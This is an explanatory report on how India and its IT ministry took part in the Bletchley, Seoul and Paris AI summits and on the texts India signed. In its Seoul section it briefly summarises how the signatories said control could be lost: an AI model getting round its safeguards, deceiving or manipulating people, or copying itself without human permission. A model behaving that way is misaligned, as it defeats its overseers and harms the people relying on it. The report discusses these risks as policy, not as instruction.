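# India and its IT ministry at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

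## The AI summits and who speaks for India at them

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second, in Seoul and online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. India took part in all four summits, and at the first it was one of nearly thirty delegations.

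### From safety to action

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and limited it to about 150 people. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK Government looked forward to more "AI Safety Summits" in Korea and France, but neither country kept the name. The Korean meeting became the AI Seoul Summit, with innovation and inclusivity as themes alongside safety. When it closed, the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* already called the French meeting the AI Action Summit. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Its organisers prioritised practical uses and economic opportunity, and safety became one subject among several.

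That change suited a government that wanted to discuss who gets to use AI. Delegates had raised the matter at Bletchley, but the UK Government's summary lists equity last among eight policies for later sessions.

The Seoul summit also had separate sessions for leaders and ministers. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired the leaders' virtual session on the first day, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes, and the ministers met on the second. Ten countries and the EU backed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. India signed only the ministers' statement.

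None of these texts is a treaty. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published, the countries "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and they allow for approaches that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". No parliament had to ratify the declaration and no court can enforce it. New Zealand joined almost a year later without the others having to reopen it. The Council of Europe, by contrast, was negotiating a binding treaty on AI and human rights at the time of the summit. Several delegates at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course", according to the chair's summary, and The Independent also treated binding rules as something for later. A government that signs a summit text and then ignores it breaks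 no law, but other governments can quote the text back to it. The evidence about what India agreed to therefore lies in the exact wording, the lists of names and what India did next.

The Bletchley meeting was about frontier AI. The governments there used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", such as those behind ChatGPT. They also included narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm. A model at the frontier in November 2023 falls behind once better models arrive, and the definition sets no threshold for test scores or computing power. The declaration links frontier AI to risks from deliberate misuse and loss of control, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of most concern.

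Few firms build frontier models. The UK Government named seven leading developers that had published safety policies for the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None is Indian. India came to the discussion mainly as a country whose people would use these models, and its ministers' arguments are easiest to follow with that in mind.

### The ministry and the prime minister

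The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for AI policy in India and usually represents the country when ministers meet at a summit. Ashwini Vaishnaw was its cabinet minister during all four summits, while also serving as railways minister. A minister of state, or junior minister, serves under him. Rajeev Chandrasekhar held that post in 2023 and spoke for India at Bletchley. Jitin Prasada held it by July 2024.

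Two civil servants also appear repeatedly alongside them. S. Krishnan is MeitY's secretary, its most senior official. *AI can boost productivity, governance, financial inclusion in India* (IANS, 2026) reports a speech he gave while still in the post in May 2026. Abhishek Singh went to Bletchley as head of the National e-Governance Division, a MeitY body for digital government. By July 2024 he was an additional secretary in the ministry, according to GPAI's report on a New Delhi summit that month.

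Chandrasekhar addressed the Bletchley plenary on 1 November and was due to join a session on the misuse of frontier models, including for biological and cyber attacks. On the second day, according to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, he took part in ministerial round tables and met his counterparts from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. He discussed harm to users with the British minister, Viscount Camrose. His talks with Australia's Ed Husic were ordinary trade and technology diplomacy, covering skilled workers, semiconductors and cybersecurity.

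When heads of government meet, the prime minister speaks for India and the Ministry of External Affairs, the foreign ministry, handles the diplomacy. Modi therefore co-chaired the Paris summit. The ministry the host works through also seems to affect who represents India, though the evidence is thin, coming from one conference. In March 2024, South Korea's foreign minister held a conference in Seoul on AI and democracy, part of the separate Summit for Democracy, and India sent Rajkumar Ranjan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs. He asked governments to put digital inclusion, access and ethical AI first (Embassy of India, Seoul, 2024), themes close to those MeitY was using.

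### Regulation "through the prism of user harm"

India arrived at Bletchley with a position on regulation that was about six months old and had shifted as it formed. In April 2023, Vaishnaw told parliament that the government was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of its growth (Deccan Herald, *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*). By mid-May he was describing a possible framework for platforms such as ChatGPT to address biased algorithms and copyright. The government said it would draft any law with like-minded nations, according to the Times of India's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023).

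Chandrasekhar set out the lasting formula for regulating AI on 23 May, at a consultation in Mumbai on a planned Digital India Act. He said he was no "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies and that the government would regulate AI only from the standpoint of user harm, meaning damage to the people who use digital platforms. Businessworld reported that the government would ban nothing in "the innovation space" unless it was linked to such harm, and that bodies like the central bank and the securities regulator could add safeguards in their own fields. *New Tech to Face Regulation Wall in User Harm Cases* (2023), in Financial Express, reported him as saying that the guardrails would go into the new act.

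He repeated the formula on 9 June as a way to protect "digital nagriks", or digital citizens, according to Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). That week he rejected a proposal from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a single global body to regulate AI. He said that India had its own experts and views on norms, and that countries should have a say in the rules, as reported in Business Today's *Will regulate AI, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar on Digital India Bill* (2023).

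Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the government had swung from one extreme to the other, and advised against a comprehensive law that would soon be out of date. The complaint is partly fair, because the government was not considering any law in April but was considering a framework by the middle of May, which is a change of policy. Its April and June positions do not flatly contradict each other, however, since the state can leave the growth of AI alone and still hold platforms responsible for the damage they do.

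At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar was much sterner than he had been in May, when he was no fan of regulating. In the speech, which ThePrint carried as *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), he warned that governments had let innovation "get ahead of regulation" on social media, and that this had led to toxicity and misinformation. He proposed the same remedy as before, greater accountability for user harm, whether AI or the wider internet caused it. He also argued that a coalition of nations should make the rules, rather than one or two countries, an idea he credited to Modi.

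India's focus on user harm only partly fitted the subject of the summit. It meant holding a company accountable for what happened to people on its platform, whereas work on frontier risk examines what a model could do, preferably before anyone outside the company has used it. Both cover disinformation, which deceives people on a platform. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not obviously fit under user harm, because the victims may never have used the platform. India was not ignoring this kind of misuse, since Chandrasekhar's programme included a session on it. MeitY nevertheless kept the phrase, and in GPAI's report on the July 2024 summit, Krishnan was still writing of the need to prevent "user harms".

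### The Global Partnership on AI

India also came to Bletchley with a role in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body founded in 2020 that brings officials and outside experts together on research and practical projects. Its expert groups have worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. India was a founding member, and GPAI had 29 members by the end of 2023.

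Accounts differ on when India chaired GPAI. On the second day at Bletchley, Chandrasekhar spoke of India "in its capacity as the chair" of GPAI, according to the text IndiaAI published. The UK Government's account of the same summit records a welcome for India's "upcoming Chairmanship". *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) dates the chairmanship from November 2022.

The British wording was right. A country that won GPAI's chair served for three years, first as incoming chair, then as lead chair, then as outgoing chair. India won the election in 2022 with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes, and the confusion seems to have begun when MeitY announced that India would take over the chair "for 2022-23". Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022) repeated the statement. *India to assume the Chair of Global Partnership on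 Artificial Intelligence* (Singal, 2022) made the same headline claim but listed Japan as lead chair and India as incoming chair. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022), also said Japan would hold the chair for a year from November 2022.

Later Indian sources agree with the Japanese one. In December 2023 the prime minister's office described India as the incoming chair and the lead chair for 2024 (PMIndia, *PM to inaugurate the annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) summit*, 2023). Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists India as incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025. In July 2024 Prasada said India had completed six months as chair, so it became lead chair around the new year. Its time as lead chair ended before 4 December 2024, when GPAI met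 in Belgrade with Serbia and Slovakia as co-chairs (GPAI, 2024). Chandrasekhar therefore claimed the title about two months early, although India was already part of GPAI's leadership and was about to host its annual meeting.

That meeting opened in New Delhi on 12 December 2023, and the next day the ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), usually called the New Delhi declaration. They supported India's intention, as lead chair for 2024, to promote projects aimed at "equitable access to critical resources for AI research and innovation". They listed AI computing first among these resources, ahead of datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds, and access was to comply with intellectual property and data protection law. They also backed joint work to develop the "necessary knowledge, skills, infrastructure, policies" and risk management for using AI well, including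 in low- and middle-income countries, and made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI.

The ministers made only modest commitments. They supported an intention of India's but set no budget, amount of computing or date, and no member promised to share a machine. Chandrasekhar, quoted in Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), stressed that the 29 members had adopted the text unanimously after four and a half hours of talks, and that it would put GPAI "at the front and centre of shaping the future of AI". Unanimity was presumably easier to reach because the text committed the members to so little. Still, the declaration put access to computing, which the Indian side cared about, on the agenda of a body that includes the United States and Britain. People in the negotiations told Chaudhuri that this access mattered at least as much as safety and risk,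 which they saw as the main concern of those two governments.

The New Delhi declaration had committed GPAI's members to strengthening its "independent and unique identity", but on 3 July 2024, with Prasada in the chair, they agreed to join it to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries to which India does not belong. In the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), MeitY emphasises that all members would take part on an equal footing, whether or not they were in the OECD. The combined partnership started with 44 members. By February 2026 GPAI (2026) listed among its key projects live data on AI computing capacity, which can show which countries lack computing power but does not supply it.

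## What India signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and what it was not party to

India joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023 and the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May 2024. In both, it accepted stronger language about dangerous AI than its minister had used in his Bletchley speech. At each summit, ten countries and the EU also made a separate agreement on testing models and on safety research, and India was not party to either.

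### Catastrophic harm and user harm

In the declaration published by the UK Government, the countries at Bletchley agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm means misuse by people, while unintentional harm includes "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where a system does something other than what its makers or users meant. The countries were worried because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

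The word "potential" leaves the probability open, so India could have signed even if it thought catastrophe very unlikely. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the first day's round table on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. The round table also raised the possibility of a pause in some parts of frontier development, which was not included in the declaration.

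Chandrasekhar pointed to the damage social media had already done and proposed a "new regime" of accountability for user harm. He did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control in the remarks that ThePrint carried.

The declaration covers that concern, which was India's main subject, but more or less only in the preamble. The signatories listed bias, privacy and deceptive content among the problems to address and called them "critically important". Their agenda for joint work, however, was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk and develop policies to match.

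Chandrasekhar said he did not understand phrases like "AI for good", and asked, "Is there an AI for bad?" The summit held a panel discussion titled "AI for good" the same day. He meant that nobody should doubt that technology must serve the good, but this is hard to reconcile with his own account of how social media had gone bad.

The speech and the declaration agree most on the duties of companies. The signatories placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, to be met through testing, evaluations and other measures. Chandrasekhar said that innovators must "demonstrate accountability and uphold the law". He was asking for legal duties, though, while the signatories only encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The clause was easy for India to accept because few of the developers it applied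 to were based there.

The declaration's signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and could classify risks according to national circumstances. Chandrasekhar, however, warned about what happens when governments are too lenient towards innovation. The round table on national policy tried to reconcile the two aims, concluding that regulation and innovation should go "hand in hand". In practice, the clause on national circumstances allowed India either to regulate on the basis of user harm or to wait, while remaining within the declaration.

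Chandrasekhar wanted a coalition of nations to make the rules, and the signatories went only part of the way towards that. They promised to work through existing international forums and to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier safety. This gives more countries a part in the research, but it creates no body for writing rules together. The closest parallel to Chandrasekhar's argument is in the chair's summary of the round table on science, which warned against the "concentration of power we have seen with the internet" and called for geographical and linguistic inclusion. The summaries do not attribute views to delegates, so they don't show whether India made this argument.

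The signatories "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth, but they promised no money or computing power. Delegates were blunter in discussion, and the UK Government recorded their concern that developing countries might lack the technology needed to design AI and still feel its effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme at the summit, but it was for work across Africa.

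The government's IndiaAI portal reported that the declaration stressed aligning AI with human intentions and encouraged deeper exploration of AI's potential, but left out the declaration's references to catastrophic harm and the special responsibility of developers. On the summit's second day, Chandrasekhar spoke about improving public services with AI and said India's approach was to use AI to "transform people's lives" while reducing user harm. None of this contradicts the declaration, but it suggests that India signed a frontier safety text without making frontier safety a priority of its own.

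### India's nominee to the safety report

Every country in the Bletchley group, including India, also backed a scientific report on advanced AI. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak compared it to the work of the UN's climate science panel and said that every country had committed to nominate experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it.

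India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a professor of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to an advisory panel with nominees from the 30 countries invited to Bletchley and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to *International AI Safety Report*, a UK government notice listing the members, the panel advises Bengio on the content of the report, and its members promote the findings in their own countries. The role is advisory, and the report summarises evidence without making policy recommendations, so Ravindran's membership does not bind MeitY to anything.

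Some governments nominated officials, such as a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and France's national coordinator for AI. India, like Brazil and China, chose an academic, which gave the panel a researcher's judgement but is weaker evidence of the Indian government's views. Ravindran's standing also rests on his later appointment to a separate UN scientific panel of 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review, according to United Nations in India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*.

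### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

India was in the middle of a general election when the ministers met in Seoul on 22 May 2024. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who had accompanied Chandrasekhar to Bletchley, took part for India, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs. Singh was a civil servant, although the statement opens with "We, the Ministers". The election is a likely reason no minister attended, but the External Affairs ministry does not give it as the reason.

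The Seoul statement, which he took part in agreeing, is much more specific than the Bletchley one. The Bletchley signatories had named biotechnology as an area of concern. In the Seoul text reproduced by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the signatories recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also described how control might be lost if a model gets round its safeguards, deceives or manipulates people, or copies and adapts itself without explicit human permission. India agreed to this text even though its public language about user harm covers little of it.

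The ministers then took up risk thresholds, the points at which the risk from a model would be severe unless someone reduced it. To set one, a government or company has to choose a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, find a way to measure it, and decide how much of it is too much without safeguards. The countries planned to do this with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The wording leaves every government free to reject those proposals.

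Some of these clauses applied to India more than others. The ministers recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", where those models could pose severe risks. India had few or no such models, so it had little to evaluate. The ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks for the risks from frontier models deployed or used in their countries. That clause applies to India, since it would cover a foreign chatbot with millions of Indian users.

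Other clauses were closer to what India had been asking for. The ministers wanted safety testing to take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". This matters in a country with as many languages as India, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hindi or Tamil. The ministers also committed to AI education and capacity-building, and recognised a need for joint research and training with developing countries. "Committed" is firmer than the "welcome" of the Bletchley text. They also committed to making "AI-related resources" easier for start-ups, universities and individuals to access. GPAI's members had supported something similar in New Delhi five months earlier but, unlike them, the Seoul ministers did not mention computing power by name.

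The statement does not show whether India proposed these passages, and South Korea had made inclusivity one of the summit's three themes.

Brazil, China and Ireland joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined only the Seoul statement. China still attended the Seoul summit. It is one of the 20 governments on the UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which does not include eight of the countries that agreed the statement. India is on the participants list and also agreed the statement.

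### The agreements among ten countries

The ten countries in the smaller group were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They and the EU made their agreements in a leaders' track, parallel to the texts that the wider group agreed.

| Text | Date | Who agreed | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
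| Bletchley safety-testing statement | 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and AI companies | No |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |

On the first day at Bletchley, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, chaired the round table on misuse that Chandrasekhar was due to join. Participants concluded that models like GPT-4 made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that governments and companies had to work together, "especially on testing". The next day Canada, but not India, joined an agreement to work together on testing.

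The UK government published that agreement as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants agreed that frontier models needed testing for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated the models developed in their countries. They also planned to invest in public testing capacity, exchange staff and work towards shared methods. Companies at the session included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

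The governments planned to share test results, where it was safe, with other countries where a model "will be deployed". India could hope to receive results without being in the group, but it would have no say in which tests the group ran or which results it considered safe to share. The participants also said they would look to bring in more countries and to support testing capacity in developing countries.

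In Seoul the leaders built on this with a declaration that supported the creation of AI safety institutes. In the attached Statement of Intent, they said the institutes might cooperate by exchanging information on models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, creating evaluations together and setting up shared technical resources. They also wanted an international network "among key partners".

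What India signed the next day differs from this, but by less than the two lists suggest. The ministers also planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to work together on guidelines for safety testing, either through safety institutes or through "other relevant institutions", a phrase that covered countries without an institute. They did not agree to exchange information about particular models or to build shared technical resources. The text India signed is more explicit about the dangers than the leaders' text, which names no weapon and does not describe how a model might escape control.

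### Why India was outside the group

The best evidence is about who was invited to which meetings. Under the UK government's programme for Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak was to meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts" on the second day while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her counterparts separately. Chandrasekhar was in the ministers' meetings. Singapore's prime minister was invited to Sunak's session and joined online, according to the foreign ministry's *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

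South Korea's presidential office said the hosts of the Seoul summit had invited the leaders of the G7, the group of seven wealthy democracies, along with those of Australia and Singapore, according to Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024). India was not on the list. When reporters asked why China was missing, a Korean official replied that the invitations had been discussed "mainly among those who attended last year's summit" at Bletchley, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. China and India had both attended Bletchley, so the official presumably meant the smaller leaders' session there. If so, the group from that session carried over to Seoul, which would explain why India was left out of the Seoul meeting but not why it was left out of the Bletchley session.

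It is unclear from British descriptions of the group how Sunak chose its members. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) calls them "leading AI nations" and refers to countries "developing frontier AI". India had no company at the testing session, but neither did most of the ten, including Australia, Italy and Singapore. The firms there were all American except France's Mistral and the London-based Google DeepMind. The United Arab Emirates was also outside the leaders' group, although it had two AI developers at the Seoul summit, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. A lack of frontier developers may have counted against India, but membership cannot have depended on having them.

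Sunak called the governments "like-minded", and Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that Britain described the second day's group as countries "with shared values". This helps explain why China was excluded, but not why India and Switzerland were outside the group. Indian officials also thought of themselves as like-minded. ThePrint reported that Chandrasekhar was going into the second day to discuss a framework for AI "among like-minded nations", referring to the ministers' meetings.

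Rank is another possibility, since India had sent a junior minister to Bletchley. But Britain's summary describes those in the leaders' session as "world leaders and their deputies", so a country did not need to send its head of government. India could have sent someone more senior if Britain had asked, but it is unclear whether Britain did.

India may also have preferred to stay out. A government that disliked rules made by one or two countries might have had doubts about a testing scheme built around American companies and two new institutes in Washington and London. But neither Chandrasekhar's reported remarks nor IndiaAI's account of the summit mentions an offer or a refusal. The leaders' wording in Seoul also would not have been hard for India to accept. They wrote of bridging digital divides, and named the UN, the G20 and GPAI among the bodies they wanted to work with. Their support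 for a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima process was probably the clause furthest from India's own diplomacy.

Britain seems to have started with the G7 and added a few partners, though no official has said so. The ten countries include all seven G7 members. Sunak said the testing agreement built on the Hiroshima process and on GPAI, and the British summary of the summit refers to the "existing close partnership" between the participants. Starting with the G7 would not explain why Britain added Singapore but not India.

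## Co-chairing the Paris summit with France

Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, less than nine months after the leaders' session in Seoul, which took place without India. His role was made public late. In early January 2025 Macron told French ambassadors that Modi would attend, according to The Free Press Journal's *France To Host AI Summit On Feb 11-12, PM Modi To Join* (2025). On 15 January one of Macron's ministers, Clara Chappaz, announced after a cabinet meeting that the summit "will be co-chaired with India", according to Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). Nine days later a spokesman for India's foreign ministry confirmed that India had accepted Macron's invitation, according to LatestLY's *MEA Confirms PM Modi's Participation at AI Summit in France*.

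Neither Chappaz nor the spokesman explained the choice. Macron wanted AI to be accessible to all, including in the Global South, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* lists this among the summit's main themes. Having a large developing country as co-chair would have helped him make that case. He and Modi also knew each other well, having met three times in 2024.

### What India shaped and what France ran

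Chappaz made the announcement less than four weeks before the summit, and the preparatory groups had been at work since the previous summer. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists their five themes as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to PTI's *AI Action Summit adds yet another aspect to growing India-France strategic partnership* (2025), MeitY's secretary, Krishnan, told reporters in Paris that India had taken part in all five groups since May 2024 and called its role "significant". *India seeks inclusive AI for Global South* (Jacob, 2025) also reports that India was in all five.

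Membership alone is weak evidence of influence, because the working groups were large. Australia was also a member and sat on the summit's steering committee, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, published by its Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The governance group is much better documented. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who had represented India at Seoul, co-chaired it with Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The meetings must have begun around July 2024, months before France named India as co-chair of the summit. It is unclear whether Singh co-chaired the group from the start.

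The group mapped the subjects that AI governance has to cover, looking for gaps and overlaps. Its members agreed early on that governance could mean codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or open standards as well as regulation. They also concluded that public infrastructure, open standards and skills were "just as important for good collective governance as texts or commitments". India had been making much the same case in GPAI, where it wanted access to computing on the agenda. Verdier also signed the conclusion, so it can't be credited to India alone.

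The group made less progress on harder questions. Its talks on making countries' standards and policies work together were "inconclusive", as were those on reconciling international law with national preferences. The co-chairs called for an AI governance system on their own behalf, admitting that the group had not properly debated the question. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives but did not publish it, because the organisations had supplied the information about themselves and the rapporteurs could not verify it.

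France ran nearly everything else. Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, led the steering committee. One committee member wrote in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* that the French government "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the British and Korean summits. Macron himself invited Donald Trump and Elon Musk. Indian officials did not claim otherwise, and on 7 February India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, spoke of a summit "that France is organizing", according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary on Prime Minister’s overseas visit* (2025).

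Macron hosted a dinner at the Élysée Palace on 10 February for heads of government, leaders of international organisations and the chief executives of large AI companies. At the plenary the next day, he invited Modi, as co-chair, to give the opening address, according to PMINDIA, the website of Modi's office.

### Modi's argument

Modi opened his speech with an experiment, according to the official text on PMINDIA. He said an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if a user asks it to draw someone writing with their left hand, it will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. AI handles what is rare in its training data badly, which also affects speakers of languages with little text online. Modi did not make that connection explicitly, but later in the speech he asked for data sets "free from biases" and for technology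 rooted in "local ecosystems".

Modi then said that AI was developing and spreading at unprecedented speed, and that countries depended on one another for it. They therefore needed to work together on governance, setting rules and standards that would reflect common values, address the risks and "build trust". A delegate at Bletchley could have made the same points. But Modi added that governance was "not just about managing risks and rivalries". It also meant promoting innovation, using it for the global good, and ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were most lacking.

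By this definition, the rules for AI can fail a country even if no model causes harm, because its researchers have no computers. That gives governments without frontier developers a claim to a place in the discussion. The definition's weakness is that it covers two different problems, and a government can fix a shortage of chips without making dangerous models any safer. Modi did not suggest how to divide money or attention between the two.

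Modi's remedies included pooling resources and talent and developing open-source systems, which he said would "enhance trust and transparency". Outsiders can inspect such a system and adapt it to a local language without asking its maker. They can also remove its safeguards, which matters if the model could help someone build a weapon, a danger India had recognised at Seoul. Modi did not discuss this trade-off. The dangers he asked governments to address were cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes, and the last two fit MeitY's older category of user harm.

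Modi was reassuring about jobs, saying history had shown that technology changes the nature of work and creates new kinds of it, so countries should invest in training people. But a few minutes earlier he had said that AI is "very different from other technology milestones in human history". If it is that different, past experience is a poorer guide to its effect on employment, though his call for retraining makes sense either way.

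He said that AI would need green power, but he also wanted models to be efficient in their size, data and use of resources, pointing out that the human brain composes poetry on less power than most light bulbs use. This position made environmental sense and also served India's political interests, since smaller models are cheaper to train and run in a country short of computing power.

Modi then offered India's record as an example to others. He said India had built digital public infrastructure, meaning shared, open systems on which governments and businesses can run their services, for 1.4 billion people at very low cost. It was also building a large language model suited to its diversity, and a public-private partnership was giving start-ups and researchers affordable computing power. He said India was ready to share its "experience and expertise", but he did not offer other countries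 any of the computing power.

Near the end, he acknowledged that some people "worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans", but said that only humans hold "the key to our collective future and shared destiny" and that this sense of responsibility must guide them. It is hard to dispute that humans are responsible, but his reply assumes they will stay in control, which is what people with this worry doubt. Nine months earlier, the ministers' statement that India joined at Seoul had described how humans could lose control.

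### New bodies and an agreement with France

Modi's closing address was only a few sentences long. According to the text on PMINDIA, he welcomed the decision to set up an "AI Foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI", and congratulated Macron and France "for these initiatives". By his own account, at least, these were French projects that India was backing.

The foundation was to draw money from governments, companies and philanthropies, and its plans included work on linguistic diversity and on tools for trust and safety, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Leaked*. It was probably closely tied to the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which the summit's leaders also announced. India launched the platform with Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia, according to *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025). The platform was to support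 projects in data, model development, auditing, computing and training, and it was the Paris announcement closest to Modi's call to pool resources.

The second body appears to be the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France led with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. India joined the coalition, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*.

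Modi also said that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) must become "truly global in nature" and take more account of the Global South. GPAI's ministers met informally during the summit, and Krishnan said India had pressed for a larger membership. Modi offered to host the next summit, and Macron's office confirmed the same day that India would do so, according to Odisha Bytes' *India To Host Next Global AI Summit Later This Year*. The date later moved to February 2026. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the series to end because Paris had produced so few tangible results.

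Modi and Macron made a separate agreement that week, the India-France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. It comes first in the Embassy of India, Paris' *List of Outcomes* (2025), ahead of a letter of intent for a joint centre for the digital sciences. The two countries said they would seek AI norms and standards that "reflect democratic values" (The Tribune, *India and France seek to ensure AI norms "reflect democratic values"*), and they recalled a joint commitment to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" (quoted by ETV Bharat). The summit's statement, which China signed, mentions human rights but not democratic values. The two countries' joint statement on Modi's visit (published by PMINDIA) refers to an AI "roadmap", presumably the declaration.

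### The leaders' statement

The summit's main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Fifty-eight countries signed it, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

The statement's wording was largely settled before the leaders arrived. The 30 January draft that Transformer obtained is almost identical to the final version. On 7 February the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gave EU delegations the text for adoption, with "a minor update in the title". Modi's speech cannot have influenced the wording, so if Indian officials influenced it, they did so earlier. The draft included the line "Co-chaired by France and India", but neither it nor the final version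 shows who proposed which passage.

Much of the statement suited India in any case. The signatories wrote of the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" in AI and to help developing countries build capacity. Their first priority was to make AI more accessible to reduce digital divides. They also wanted to avoid "market concentration", though none of the actions they listed deals with it directly. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and proposed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and for the UN scientific panel to which Ravindran was later appointed.

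The statement covers safety in a paragraph of three sentences. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the testing of frontier models.

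The risk thresholds are missing too. At Seoul, India and 26 other countries had hoped to have proposals ready for this summit. The Paris signatories did not present any or set a new date, and the governance group's co-chairs did not mention thresholds in their summary. By contrast, CSIS found that many of the companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul had produced them, although none presented its framework at the Paris event.

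The list of signatories is twice as long as Bletchley's and includes seven African countries, up from three. But 33 of the 58 countries are European, including every EU member, and India is the only one from South Asia. Of the ten countries in the leaders' track at Bletchley and Seoul, all but Britain and the United States signed.

### Why Britain and the United States refused

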